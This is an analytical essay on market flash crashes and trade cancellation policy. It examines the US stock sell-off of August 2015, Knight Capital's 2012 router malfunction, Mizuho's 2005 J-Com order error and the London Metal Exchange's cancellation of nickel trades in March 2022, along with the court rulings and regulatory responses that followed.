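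US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after a period of falling prices in the United States and abroad. By 9:45, fifteen minutes after the open, more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 had already hit their lowest price of the day, at least 10% below the previous close. So had more than 40% of the companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq. These figures come from an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

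SEC chair Mary Jo White said the Limit Up-Limit Down bands had paused trading in a number of securities, many of them exchange-traded funds and similar products. Some of these appeared to have traded sharply below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Investors who sold at those prices presumably lost the most, as in 2010.

This event is the weakest of the four as a test of cancellation. Part of the fall reflected worries already pushing prices down worldwide, the pauses affected the recovery in ways that are hard to isolate, and the exchanges could still cancel some trades inside the bands.

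### The five events side by side

| Event | Largest move | Recovery | Trades cancelled or repriced | Who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | Dow 9.16% below previous close | 543 points regained in about 90 seconds, after a fall of 573 in five minutes | 20,761 trades cancelled; about 0.25% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 | Sellers whose trades stood; hedged buyers whose trades did not |
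| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | 10-year yield down 0.16 points (price up roughly 1.4%) | 0.13 points regained in five minutes | None on the platforms studied | Buyers near the top |
| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Over 20% of S&P 500 companies down 10% or more | Those companies' lows came by 9:45 a.m.; later gains varied | Unclear | Sellers of funds at a discount, among others |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | 9–10% | Mostly within ten minutes | One trade reported cancelled; some banks sought a common low | Sellers near the low, including companies |
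| Nordic shares, 2 May 2022 | OMX Stockholm 30 down as much as 8% | Most of the loss regained quickly; closed 1.9% down | None in Stockholm | Citigroup ($48 million) and others who sold |

The price moves are not directly comparable, since 1.4% is very large for Treasuries but ordinary for a single share. Prices in Treasuries and sterling recovered within minutes even though almost nobody cancelled trades, so a fast recovery does not require cancellation. Some people still lost money permanently in all five events.

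### Why prices recover without an undo

Suppose a fund manager thinks a pound is worth about $1.25. The price suddenly drops to $1.15, and she has seen no news to explain it, so she buys £10 million for $11.5 million. If the pound returns to $1.24, she can sell for $12.4 million and make $900,000. Her purchase also helps push the price back up, as do the purchases of everyone else with the same idea.

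She can do this because she can judge what a pound is worth without relying on the last trade. A minute earlier many people were paying about $1.25, and nothing has happened since to make Britain poorer. With an exchange-traded fund, she can add up the value of the shares it holds, and with Treasuries, she can compare the bond with the futures contract. She also needs cash or credit, and she must be able to keep her profit.

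Buyers of this sort did appear in the sterling crash. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) used the UK's Financial Conduct Authority's records of currency derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange currencies at a set price on a later date. Dealers' trading volume fell to less than 1% of its normal level. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms bought instead, though at worse prices than dealers would normally have offered. These firms took part in 98% of trading by volume, compared with 35% in normal times. More than half of those trades were with companies and private individuals, who were mainly selling.

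The pound's rebound therefore probably moved money from companies and individuals to hedge funds and other investors. Some people will find this unfair, which is the best argument for cancelling trades even when prices recover on their own. But cancelling them would also remove the prospect of profit that led the buyers to buy while others were leaving the market.

### When buyers stay away

Buyers may hold back because they suspect that the sellers know something they don't. A pound at $1.15 is not a bargain if the price is low because someone has early news of a disaster. David Easley and co-authors proposed that dealers withdraw for this reason when too many of their customers seem better informed than they are. Schroeder and colleagues tested the idea on sterling and found no support for it, as dealers were better informed than their customers during the crash.

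They found more support for the simpler explanation that dealers could not safely hold any more pounds. A dealer that buys from a customer normally sells to another dealer soon afterwards. Trades between dealers fell from 61% of transactions to 2%, and dealers could hedge only 31% of their customers' trades. Even a dealer that was sure the pound was cheap might have refused to buy, because it had nobody to sell to and a limit on how much it could lose that night.

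A buyer can also lose her estimate of value if it comes from another market that has stopped working. Schroeder and colleagues found that trouble in ordinary currency trading spread to currency derivatives and back again, as dealers in each market relied on prices from the other. CME's automatic pause in sterling futures may have made this worse, since some dealers used the futures price as a guide. A pause may have helped the E-mini in 2010, but pausing a market also removes a price that traders in other markets may rely on.

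A fall in prices is most dangerous when the fall itself destroys value. Suppose a bank has borrowed heavily against its bonds. If their price drops, its lenders may demand more collateral, and the bank has to sell bonds to raise the cash, which lowers the price again. If the bank fails, its shares really are worth less than they were before the fall. Buyers are right to wait for a lower price in such a fall, because those who buy early lose money.

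### Crashes that never got the name

Flash crashes are poor evidence that markets recover, because recovery is part of how they are defined. Schroeder and colleagues define a flash crash as a rapid drop followed by a quick recovery, and a New York Fed presentation lists a return to near the starting price among the key features of a flash event. By these definitions, a price that plunges in five minutes and stays down isn't a flash crash, so it is left out of the comparison.

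A fairer test would start with every large, fast move and then ask which ones reversed. The Treasury staff's report allows a very small version of this, because it lists the only three days since 1998 on which the 10-year yield moved over a wider range than on 15 October 2014:

| Day | News | Range during the day (percentage points) | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8 October 2008 | Central banks cut interest rates together | 0.43 | 0.135 |
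| 18 March 2009 | Federal Reserve expanded its bond purchases | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 9 August 2011 | Federal Reserve gave new guidance on interest rates, days after a US credit downgrade | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 15 October 2014 | Slightly weak retail sales | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Most of the March 2009 move lasted, as one would expect after important news. The August 2011 move also followed important news, but it reversed almost as completely as the one in 2014. A reversal is therefore weak evidence that the earlier price was a mistake. An exchange that has to rule on trades within minutes has even less evidence, because it may not yet know whether the price will come back.

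Sterling's fall on 26 September 2022, three days after the British government announced large tax cuts, is a borderline case. The pound fell from just under $1.08 to $1.0327, then rose to $1.06, regaining a little more than half of the loss. Lambert (2022), in *Did Sterling Flash Crash on Monday?*, reported that people in the market were unsure what to call it. Whether it belongs in the table depends on how much of a fall must reverse for it to count as a flash crash. A stricter rule makes markets look more resilient because it leaves out falls that only partly reversed.

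### Why the comparison is still uneven

Exchanges choose which trades to cancel, and they are more likely to cancel those at prices as absurd as the one-cent trades of 2010. In the Treasury market in 2014, the price passed through every level as it rose and fell, and nobody paid anything close to a hundred times the usual price. The Treasury case therefore doesn't show that exchanges should have let the one-cent trades stand. Sterling's crash was more like the 2010 one, because buyers nearly disappeared and there were large gaps between successive prices, but sterling still fell only about 10%.

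The events differ in other ways that could matter as much as cancellation. The pound crashed in the middle of the night in London, when the market was more vulnerable to an imbalance of orders, according to BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017). Citigroup's mistake came on a UK holiday, and trading in Stockholm had volatility guards for individual shares. With only five events and so many differences between them, nobody can estimate how much cancellation lengthens or shortens a recovery.

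The comparison is also weak evidence of how the fear of cancellation affects buyers. A trader who bought Swedish shares during the crash did not yet know that Nasdaq would let her purchase stand, and she may have paid less or bought fewer shares because of that doubt. To measure this effect, researchers would need to find a share that traded on two exchanges during a crash, one of which had promised in advance to cancel nothing, and see where buyers offered more.

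## Knight Capital and Mizuho Securities

Citigroup could easily afford the $48 million it lost through its 2022 mistake. Two other firms lost far more through earlier mistakes. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in 2012, and Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, lost about ¥40 billion in 2005. Prices recovered both times, but US exchanges let nearly all of Knight's trades stand, and Mizuho had to pay for its trades even though it had sold shares that did not exist.

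### Knight's faulty router

Knight carried out orders for brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, and handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, still contained code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how that code started running again.

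Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code on the router's servers, and this code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

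When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades for 397 million shares in 154 companies while handling 212 small customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

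Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. According to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), its buying had pushed up many prices, and it seems to have lost money when it sold the overpriced shares back. The size of the loss is some evidence that prices recovered, because Knight could have sold the shares for roughly what it had paid if prices had stayed where it pushed them.

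### Six companies out of about 140

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed unusual trades in about 140 companies and cancelled trades in six of them (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). One was Wizzard Software, whose shares rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9% within minutes and Harley-Davidson fell 12%, but neither was among the six.

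Under the clearly erroneous rule, the cut-off for cancelling trades in an event involving twenty or more securities was 30%, and the price moves in Abercrombie and Harley-Davidson were well below that. If the router had malfunctioned only in those two stocks, the cut-off at their prices would have been 5%, and some of the trades would probably have qualified. Knight's mistake was harder to undo because it affected so many companies. The SEC counted 37 whose share price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half of the trading, so a lower cut-off might have saved Knight a lot of money.

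Regulators had a good reason not to lower the cut-off for Knight. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that clearly defined rules had guided the exchanges and given the market certainty. The fixed cut-offs were meant to end the guesswork of 2010. If regulators had made an exception for Knight, traders in the next crash would have had to guess whether the firm losing money was important enough to save.

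Letting the trades stand left some other investors unprotected. Knight's orders had moved the prices at which they traded with each other, and the SEC noted that some got worse prices as a result. Someone who bought Abercrombie shares near the peak price from an ordinary seller, for example, had no claim on anyone.

### Who paid for Knight's mistake

Knight's loss was larger than its previous quarter's revenue of $289 million. Its share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days, and Vanguard and E-Trade temporarily stopped sending it orders. Within a week, a group of investors including Getco, another trading firm, bought about $400 million of securities convertible into a majority stake in Knight. Knight and Getco merged on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

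Knight said that none of its customers lost money through the faulty trades. Its shareholders bore the loss, first when the share price fell and then when they gave up most of the company to the investors who rescued it. This was a fairly good outcome for a refused cancellation, since the business survived and its owners bore the cost. But it depended on finding $400 million from investors within days, and a firm with a less valuable business might not have managed that.

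### An order for more shares than existed

On 8 December 2005, J-Com, a staffing company, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A Mizuho customer wanted to sell one share for ¥610,000. A Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, although J-Com had only 14,500 shares, and pressed Enter twice to get past a warning.

No shares traded at ¥1. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005) explained that buyers were already bidding ¥672,000 when Mizuho's order arrived, and the first trades took place at that price. This set the day's price limits at ¥100,000 above and below. The system then treated the rest of the order as an offer to sell at the lower limit, ¥572,000. Buyers therefore got a discount of at most 15% on the opening price, far smaller than in the one-cent trades of 2010.

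Mizuho noticed the mistake in less than 90 seconds. A defect in the exchange's system blocked cancellation of an order if the system had moved it to the price limit and buyers were still trading against it. The times below come from a Tokyo High Court judgment translated by Sumida in *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade*.

| Time | Event | J-Com shares sold |
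|---|---|---:|
| 9:27:56 | Mizuho's order takes effect | – |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho tries to cancel it | 1,822 |
| 9:31:29 | Sales exceed the number of shares in existence | 14,696 |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach three times that number | 43,535 |
| 9:35:43 | Mizuho starts buying from itself | – |
| 9:37:17 | Mizuho finishes buying | – |
| 9:37:25 | The exchange phones to say it will halt trading | – |

Exchange staff had spotted the order by 9:28. When one of them suggested halting trading, others objected that a halt would deny people the chance to trade. They also assumed that Mizuho would cancel the order. In the end, a Mizuho employee thought of entering buy orders to fill the rest of the sell order.

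According to Senzu (2013), in *The Legal Responsibilities of the Stock Exchange to Participants*, Mizuho bought 467,688 shares from itself in this way, which implies that other people had bought about 142,000. Some of these buyers had guessed that the seller had made a mistake and would have to buy the shares back, and their buying pushed the price up to its upper limit of ¥772,000. Mizuho bought some back but still owed just over 96,000 shares, nearly seven times as many as existed.

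### Cash instead of shares

The exchange had no system for cancelling executed trades, and Mizuho probably could not have cancelled its trades under contract law either. Japanese law allowed people to cancel some contracts made by mistake, but Senzu thought a court would reject a claim of mistake because Mizuho had been grossly negligent.

The clearing house, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, had an emergency rule that let it change settlement terms when there were too few shares to deliver. On 12 December it used the rule to make Mizuho pay the buyers in cash. This was the first such cash settlement in 55 years, according to reports collected with The Nihon Keizai Shimbun's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005).

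The clearing house had to choose a price for a share that had traded for only one day. Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share, according to Euromoney's *TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder*. A buyer who had paid ¥572,000 therefore made ¥340,000 on a share that Mizuho never delivered. The settlement compensated buyers instead of reversing their trades, so they kept their profits.

Mizuho put its loss at ¥27 billion on the day of the mistake, but the final figure was about ¥40.7 billion, as reported in The Japan Times' *TSE won't appeal Mizuho ruling* (2009). The settlement price accounts for nearly all of the increase. It was ¥140,000 above the last market price, which added about ¥13.4 billion on 96,000 shares. The higher price wasn't necessarily unfair, because the daily limit had stopped the market price from rising any further.

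The wider market recovered before the clearing house had decided anything. The Nikkei average, an index of large Japanese companies, fell 301 points on 8 December, partly because traders sold shares in brokers without knowing which one had made the mistake. It regained 221 points the next day, when the value of trading on the exchange's main section reached a record. By then Mizuho had identified itself, and it had over ¥380 billion of its own capital to cover the loss. Knowing which firm was losing money and whether it could pay probably mattered more to traders than having the trades undone.

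UBS's Japanese securities firm made about ¥12 billion from Mizuho's mistake. After a government minister criticised firms for exploiting it, UBS and five other brokers said they would give up their profits. The brokers' association proposed putting the money into a fund for protecting investors. Smaller brokers complained that they had broken no law, and suggested that seizing opportunities was the purpose of a market.

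### How the courts divided the loss

Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion. The exchange's rules made it liable to brokers only for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, so the case depended on whether its conduct had been that serious.

The High Court ruled in 2013 that the software defect did not amount to gross negligence. The system had run for more than five years without the problem appearing, and the two sides disagreed about whether anyone could have found it. But the court held that the exchange was grossly negligent in failing to halt trading. It reasoned that staff should have seen by 9:33:30 that buyers were owed more shares than existed, and could have stopped trading by 9:35.

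The courts therefore made the exchange pay only for losses on trades after 9:35, and reduced that amount by 30% because Mizuho had also been careless. The award was ¥10.7 billion, which implies that the later trades had cost about ¥15 billion. Mizuho was left with about three-quarters of the total loss. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' final appeals in 2015, and Mizuho recorded a gain of about ¥12.8 billion including interest, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. (“TSE”)* (2015).

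Senzu, discussing the earlier District Court ruling, thought Mizuho should have borne more of the loss. He compared it to a householder who starts a fire through gross carelessness and then complains that the firefighters were too slow. The comparison seems fair for the typing error but less convincing for the failed cancellation, because Mizuho had followed the exchange's manual and the exchange's own system had prevented the cancellation.

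### Does paying for mistakes make firms careful?

Knight could have prevented its loss cheaply. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server. The people who traded with Knight could not have prevented the mistake. If exchanges cancel the trades of careless firms, those firms save money on controls while other people bear part of the risk.

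Suppose a check costs $50,000 a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing $460 million. It saves an average of $460,000 a year, so the firm should pay for it. But if the firm expects exchanges to cancel enough trades to remove nine-tenths of the loss, the check saves only $46,000 a year, and the firm is better off without it. This weaker incentive to prevent mistakes is the best argument for refusing to undo them, and it applies even when the traders on the other side did nothing to deserve their profits.

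Mizuho became more careful. According to Mizuho Financial Group's *Improvement Measures to Prevent the Placement of Erroneous Orders* (2006), it required a second person to confirm warnings, planned to limit orders by the number of shares in existence, and halved the pay of the broker's president for three months. But Japan's financial regulator had ordered it to improve, and in 2006 the Tokyo Stock Exchange also began requiring brokers to limit the size of orders, according to the exchange's *Order Management Guidelines* (2018). So it is impossible to tell how much of this Mizuho would have done because of its ¥40 billion loss alone.

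Other evidence suggests that firms learn less from losses than the argument assumes. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. In 2001 UBS's Japanese arm made almost the same typing error as Mizuho, offering 610,000 shares in the advertising company Dentsu at ¥16 each instead of 16 shares at ¥610,000. When Mizuho made its error four years later, its system still let an employee click past a warning, and UBS profited most from the mistake.

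### The case for undoing a mistake

The size of a firm's loss is also a poor measure of how careless it was. If the exchange had accepted Mizuho's first cancellation, Mizuho would have sold only 1,822 shares. Even settling those at ¥912,000 a share, it would have lost at most about ¥0.6 billion. The same typing error cost more than sixty times as much because of a defect in the exchange's software and several minutes of hesitation.

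A loss that large can destroy a firm that many people rely on. If Knight had failed, its employees and creditors would have suffered because a software update had missed one server, and its customers would have had to find another firm quickly. Many of the traders who gained from the mistake were just lucky. Taking back an unexpected profit that someone has not yet spent or relied on seems less harmful than putting a large firm out of business.

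Regulators could try to combine the benefits of both policies by cancelling the trades and fining the firm. But a fine large enough to replace the incentive of a $460 million loss could have bankrupted Knight just as easily. Knight paid the SEC (2013) a $12 million penalty, which it would surely have accepted in exchange for having its trades cancelled.

It is better to stop faulty orders early, so that nobody has to choose between deterring such errors and keeping the firm solvent. The account that collected Knight's unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Even an automatic stop at fifty times that limit would have left Knight with a loss it could afford. Because Knight had no such stop and investors were able to rescue it, refusing to cancel the trades was probably the right decision.

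### Tokyo's rule for impossible deliveries

From 30 September 2007, the Tokyo Stock Exchange made it possible to cancel executed trades. Under its *Canceling Executed Transactions*, a mistaken order must normally have led to trades in more than 20% of a company's listed shares, and settlement must be extremely difficult. For J-Com, the threshold would have been 2,900 shares, which Mizuho passed within about two minutes of first trying to cancel its order.

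Counterparties to a cancelled trade may have to bear their own losses. The Sapporo Securities Exchange adopted a similar rule at the same time, described in its *取引所取引に係る約定取消しルールの制定に伴う「業務規程」等の一部改正について* (2007). Under that rule, counterparties can claim compensation from the broker that made the mistake only if the broker acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

These rules protect settlement rather than careless brokers. Nagoya Stock Exchange's *「取引所取引に係る約定取消しルールの制定について」に寄せられたパブリック・コメントの結果について* (2007) records a securities firm's request that the rules include cases in which the exchange's own fault had blocked a cancellation. The exchange replied that cancelling trades affects all other participants, so it would do so only when the whole market was in serious disorder.

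The Tokyo rule creates awkward incentives. A broker that mistakenly sells 5% of a company's shares will usually have to find and pay for them, while one that sells several times the number in existence may get all its trades cancelled because they are too big to settle. In the United States, by contrast, Knight had less chance of a cancellation because its mistake had spread so widely.

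## The London Metal Exchange and nickel, March 2022

At about noon on 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. The trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Nobody had mistyped an order, as at Mizuho, and no program had gone wrong, as at Knight, so the buyers and sellers had meant to trade at those prices. The exchange cancelled the trades because it feared that several of its member firms would otherwise fail to pay what they owed.

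### From $27,000 to $101,000 a tonne

The LME's most heavily traded nickel contract is an agreement to deliver the metal in three months. The times and prices below come from the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024) and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* to the exchange (2025).

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---:|---|
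| 4 March, open | $27,080 | |
| 4 March, close | $28,919 | |
| 7 March, close | $48,078 | |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff switch off the price bands |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Highest price |
| 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | |
| 8:15 a.m. | Over $80,000 | The exchange suspends trading |
| 12:05 p.m. | – | The exchange cancels the day's trades |

The price rose partly because Russia, a large producer of nickel, had invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and traders feared that sanctions would cut off the supply. But Russia is also a large producer of aluminium, which fell by 3% on 7 March while nickel rose by 66%.

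Most of the rest came from short sellers, traders who had agreed to sell nickel later at a fixed price and would lose money if the price rose. The largest known was Tsingshan, a Chinese stainless steel maker. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (John Heilbron, 2024), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, collects press estimates that Tsingshan had sold between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes at $18,000 to $19,000 a tonne. Tsingshan produced nickel, but not of a grade that the LME accepts, so it could not deliver its own metal.

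Short sellers have to pay for their losses as they arise. Suppose a company has sold 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $27,000 a tonne and the price rises to $48,000. It then faces a margin call, a demand for $21 million in cash within hours, although it need not deliver any nickel for months. If the company cannot pay, it has to close its position by buying 1,000 tonnes. A short squeeze occurs when such purchases push the price up further, so that every other short seller owes more.

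Only about a fifth of Tsingshan's position was on the LME. The company held the rest in private contracts with banks such as JPMorgan and BNP Paribas, so the exchange could not see how much nickel Tsingshan might need to buy. Heilbron estimates that the price spike left Tsingshan facing margin calls of about $1.1 billion on its LME contracts and perhaps $4.4 billion on the private ones.

Besides the short sellers, some brokers bought nickel because their clients had missed payments on private contracts. Investment funds with no earlier short position also bought on the afternoon of 7 March. Heilbron thinks they may have wanted to raise the price until the short sellers gave in, but he offers no direct evidence. Elliott, an investment firm that later sued the exchange, had already bet on a rising price in the third quarter of 2021, when it bought options to buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000.

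The nickel spike took several days and began with real news, so it was not a flash crash. But its last stage looked a lot like one, since the price rose $31,000 in 24 minutes and lost about $21,000 of that in the next 25.

### What a clearing house does when a member fails

LME Clear, the exchange's sister company, is a central counterparty like the NSCC in the United States, so it stands between the buyer and the seller in every trade. It owes one side exactly what the other side owes it, so a change in price costs it nothing as long as both sides pay.

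If a seller defaults, LME Clear still has to pay the buyer. This risk usually lasts a day for shares, but it lasts three months for a three-month metal contract, long enough for the price to move a long way.

Clearing houses protect themselves in several ways. They collect variation margin, which covers losses that have already happened, and initial margin, a deposit against further losses. Members also pay into a shared default fund. If a member still fails to pay, the clearing house takes over its positions and gets rid of them, for example by auction. It then covers any loss in a fixed order, known as the default waterfall. At LME Clear the order was:

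1. the failed member's initial margin
2. the failed member's contribution to the default fund
3. LME Clear's own money, $22.75 million at the end of 2021
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund, which held about $1.1 billion in all
5. further demands on the surviving members

A clearing house covers losses from a default with the failed member's money first, so that careful firms pay for careless ones only when that money runs out. It also puts in some of its own money, often called its skin in the game, which gives its owners a reason to prevent defaults.

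### The $19.75 billion margin call

LME Clear had demanded about $7 billion from its members on 7 March, almost three times the record set one trading day earlier. Three members missed the first deadline, and one still had not paid by the end of the day.

At 7:24 the next morning, the exchange's head of market risk circulated the new figures. With nickel at about $80,000, members would have to pay another $19.75 billion by 9:00. The exchange expected at least five of them to default, and it later raised that estimate to seven.

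The exchange set out what would have followed in its court filings, and Heilbron works through the numbers. The seven defaults would have cost about $2.6 billion. He calculates that the failed members' initial margin would have covered half of that, and that the other half would have used up the default fund and left $220 million in losses with no money set aside to cover them.

LME Clear would then have asked the surviving members for $1.17 billion to cover the shortfall and refill the fund. The exchange thought this would cause five more defaults, bringing the total to twelve of 45 members, and add $170 million of losses.

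The exchange prepared these estimates to defend itself, so they need checking. Public data support the first-round estimate. In the first quarter of 2022, one account at LME Clear owed $2.0 billion more in variation margin than the initial margin it had posted, a gap equal to 182% of the default fund. The equivalent figure had never passed 50% at the large clearing houses Heilbron used for comparison. Such a gap becomes a loss only if the account holder fails to pay, but several members had already struggled to pay much smaller amounts.

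The second round is more speculative because it assumes that LME Clear would have refilled the fund immediately, during the crisis. Heilbron points out that refilling it then would partly defeat the fund's purpose, which is to spare surviving members a sudden demand for cash.

### Four options at nine o'clock

At 9:00, with trading already suspended, at least two dozen executives met online. They considered four options.

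Nobody who spoke wanted to let the trades stand and call for the full $19.75 billion. Adrian Farnham, the head of LME Clear, described the likely result as a "death spiral". The clearing house would take over defaulting members' short positions and have to buy nickel to close them, which would raise the price and cause more defaults. It could not have bought any while the market was closed, as the Court of Appeal noted, but it would have faced the same problem when trading resumed.

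A second option was to keep the trades but adjust their prices, much as CME does with mistaken futures trades. The executives rejected this as unfair, because people who had agreed to trade at $80,000 might never have agreed to $50,000.

The third option, which Elliott later argued for, was to let the trades stand at the agreed prices while LME Clear calculated margin from the 7 March closing price. Members would then have owed only $570 million. Farnham thought that even this might cause defaults after the heavy margin calls of the previous days. He also refused to guarantee trades made at prices up to $100,000 while holding collateral based on $48,078.

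The appeal judges agreed with him, but cancelling the trades removed only part of the danger he described. Suppose a member had sold nickel at $27,000 before the crisis and had paid margin up to Monday's close. If trading had resumed at $80,000 and the member had then failed, LME Clear would have faced a shortfall of about $32,000 a tonne, whether or not it had cancelled Tuesday's trades. It ran that risk for the eight days the market stayed closed. Cancellation did remove the losses of those who bought on Tuesday, and it gave LME Clear a consistent reason for using Monday's price.

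The remaining option was to cancel trades. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, thought fear of sanctions could explain Monday's prices but knew of nothing that could explain Tuesday's. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so he chose to go back to Monday's close, the last point at which he was confident it had been orderly.

This cut-off was blunt. By 1:22 a.m. the price had risen no higher than $50,225 that night, less than 5% above Monday's close, but the exchange cancelled trades from that period along with those at $100,000. In May 2010, US exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price.

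### Who gained and who lost

The cancellation erased about $1.3 billion of profits for some traders and equal losses for others. Suppose a company had sold nickel at $20,000 a tonne before the crisis, then panicked on Tuesday morning and bought it back at $80,000, locking in a loss of $60,000 a tonne. The cancellation restored its old position, which showed a loss of about $28,000 a tonne at Monday's price, and the company could wait for a lower price. The fund that had sold to it at $80,000 got its nickel contract back and could not sell it again for a week.

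Elliott claimed $456 million in lost profit. It had sold 9,660 tonnes that morning, according to Heilbron, so its claim came to about $47,000 a tonne. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed $15 million. AQR and four other firms sued for £80 million, and a third group of investors filed its own claim.

The cancellation also affected people who had not traded that day. LME Clear calculates margin on every nickel contract from the current price, and many private contracts also use the LME price. When the exchange returned to Monday's closing price, short sellers owed about $30,000 a tonne less, and buyers had less to collect. Press estimates put Tsingshan's total margin bill at about $15 billion before the exchange stepped in and between $4.5 billion and $8 billion afterwards.

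Tsingshan still needed more help, so its banks agreed not to demand margin or close its positions for the time being, and lenders gave it emergency credit. Trading reopened on 16 March, after this support was in place.

Heilbron concludes that the cancellation cost the sellers only trading profits, mostly from speculation. That was lucky, because a hedged seller could have lost money outright. A metal dealer who had bought nickel privately at $75,000 a tonne that morning, and hedged by selling the same amount on the LME at $80,000, would have been left with only one side of the trade, as hedged buyers were in May 2010. At Monday's price, the dealer would have lost about $27,000 a tonne. If enough members had been hedged this way, the cancellation could have caused defaults of its own.

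### The court rulings

Elliott and Jane Street sued the exchange and the clearing house. UK law protects exchanges from paying damages for regulatory decisions unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law. Nobody alleged bad faith, so their damages claims depended on the human right to peaceful enjoyment of one's possessions.

The exchange relied on Rule 22 of its trading rules, which lets it cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate", though the law behind the rule limits this to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that the exchange could cancel trades only after a malfunction, or under a published policy like those exchanges have for error trades. The Court of Appeal replied that the LME's rule on error trades dealt with a different problem. It also accepted that the decision was too urgent to wait for a hearing with everyone affected.

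The courts disagreed about when a trade becomes property. Jane Street had traded electronically, and LME Clear had already taken over its contracts. Elliott had agreed its trades with brokers outside the electronic system, and LME Clear had not finished matching them. The High Court held that Jane Street's contracts were possessions but Elliott's unfinished ones were not. The Court of Appeal thought Elliott's were probably possessions too, since only routine paperwork remained.

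This made no difference to the result. Both firms had accepted the LME's rules, so in the appeal judges' view their right to be paid had always depended on the exchange not using Rule 22. A clearing house's guarantee therefore protects a trader if the other side cannot pay, but not if the exchange lawfully cancels the trade.

The High Court ruled for the exchange in November 2023. Jane Street did not appeal, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 28 January 2025 because it raised no arguable point of law, according to the court's *Permission to Appeal* (2025).

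Elliott also complained that the exchange had been slow to release internal documents, including a report that Elliott said described possible conflicts of interest (Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*). The concern about conflicts is understandable because the exchange and the clearing house belong to the same profit-making group, and the clearing house would have lost money if the trades had stood. The Court of Appeal nevertheless found that the exchange had acted for the market as a whole.

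### The price bands and the fine

The judges decided whether the exchange's actions on Tuesday morning were lawful. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how the exchange had got into that position, and its findings were much more critical.

The LME had price bands that rejected orders too far from recent prices. On 7 March the wider of its two bands blocked trading for the first time in any metal, so staff widened that band from $2,350 to $6,000. That afternoon a committee considered a firm price limit but decided against it, partly because its members expected nickel to fall.

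Nobody told the small Hong Kong team that watched the market overnight about this discussion. The team sent alerts to mailboxes that nobody in London was reading. Traders were complaining that the system kept rejecting their orders, and at 4:49 a.m. the team switched the bands off. The team had learned to treat high prices as a problem only if they came from errors. The price rose by more than $41,000 in the next 79 minutes, including a jump of $5,300 between two trades eight seconds apart. Chamberlain learned of the rise because he woke up at about 5:30 and checked the price, but he did not know that the bands were off.

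It is uncertain how much the bands would have helped. They had been limiting the rise to $6,000 an hour, so nickel could still have reached about $80,000 by 8:15. But they would have prevented nearly all the trades near $100,000 and given managers more time to stop the market. The exchange stressed that the FCA did not find that price bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

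In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the LME settled early. It was the FCA's first fine against a UK investment exchange. The LME accepted the findings about its controls (FOW, 2025).

The exchange has limited nickel's daily price moves to 15% since trading resumed in March 2022. Under that limit, the price would have taken nine trading days to rise from its close on 4 March to its high on 8 March. Members now report large private positions every week. The exchange kept nickel closed during Asian hours until March 2023, when it also announced better real-time monitoring and a better method for setting the daily limits. The FCA's policy statement PS25/1, published in 2025, covers the risk that private positions pose to exchanges.

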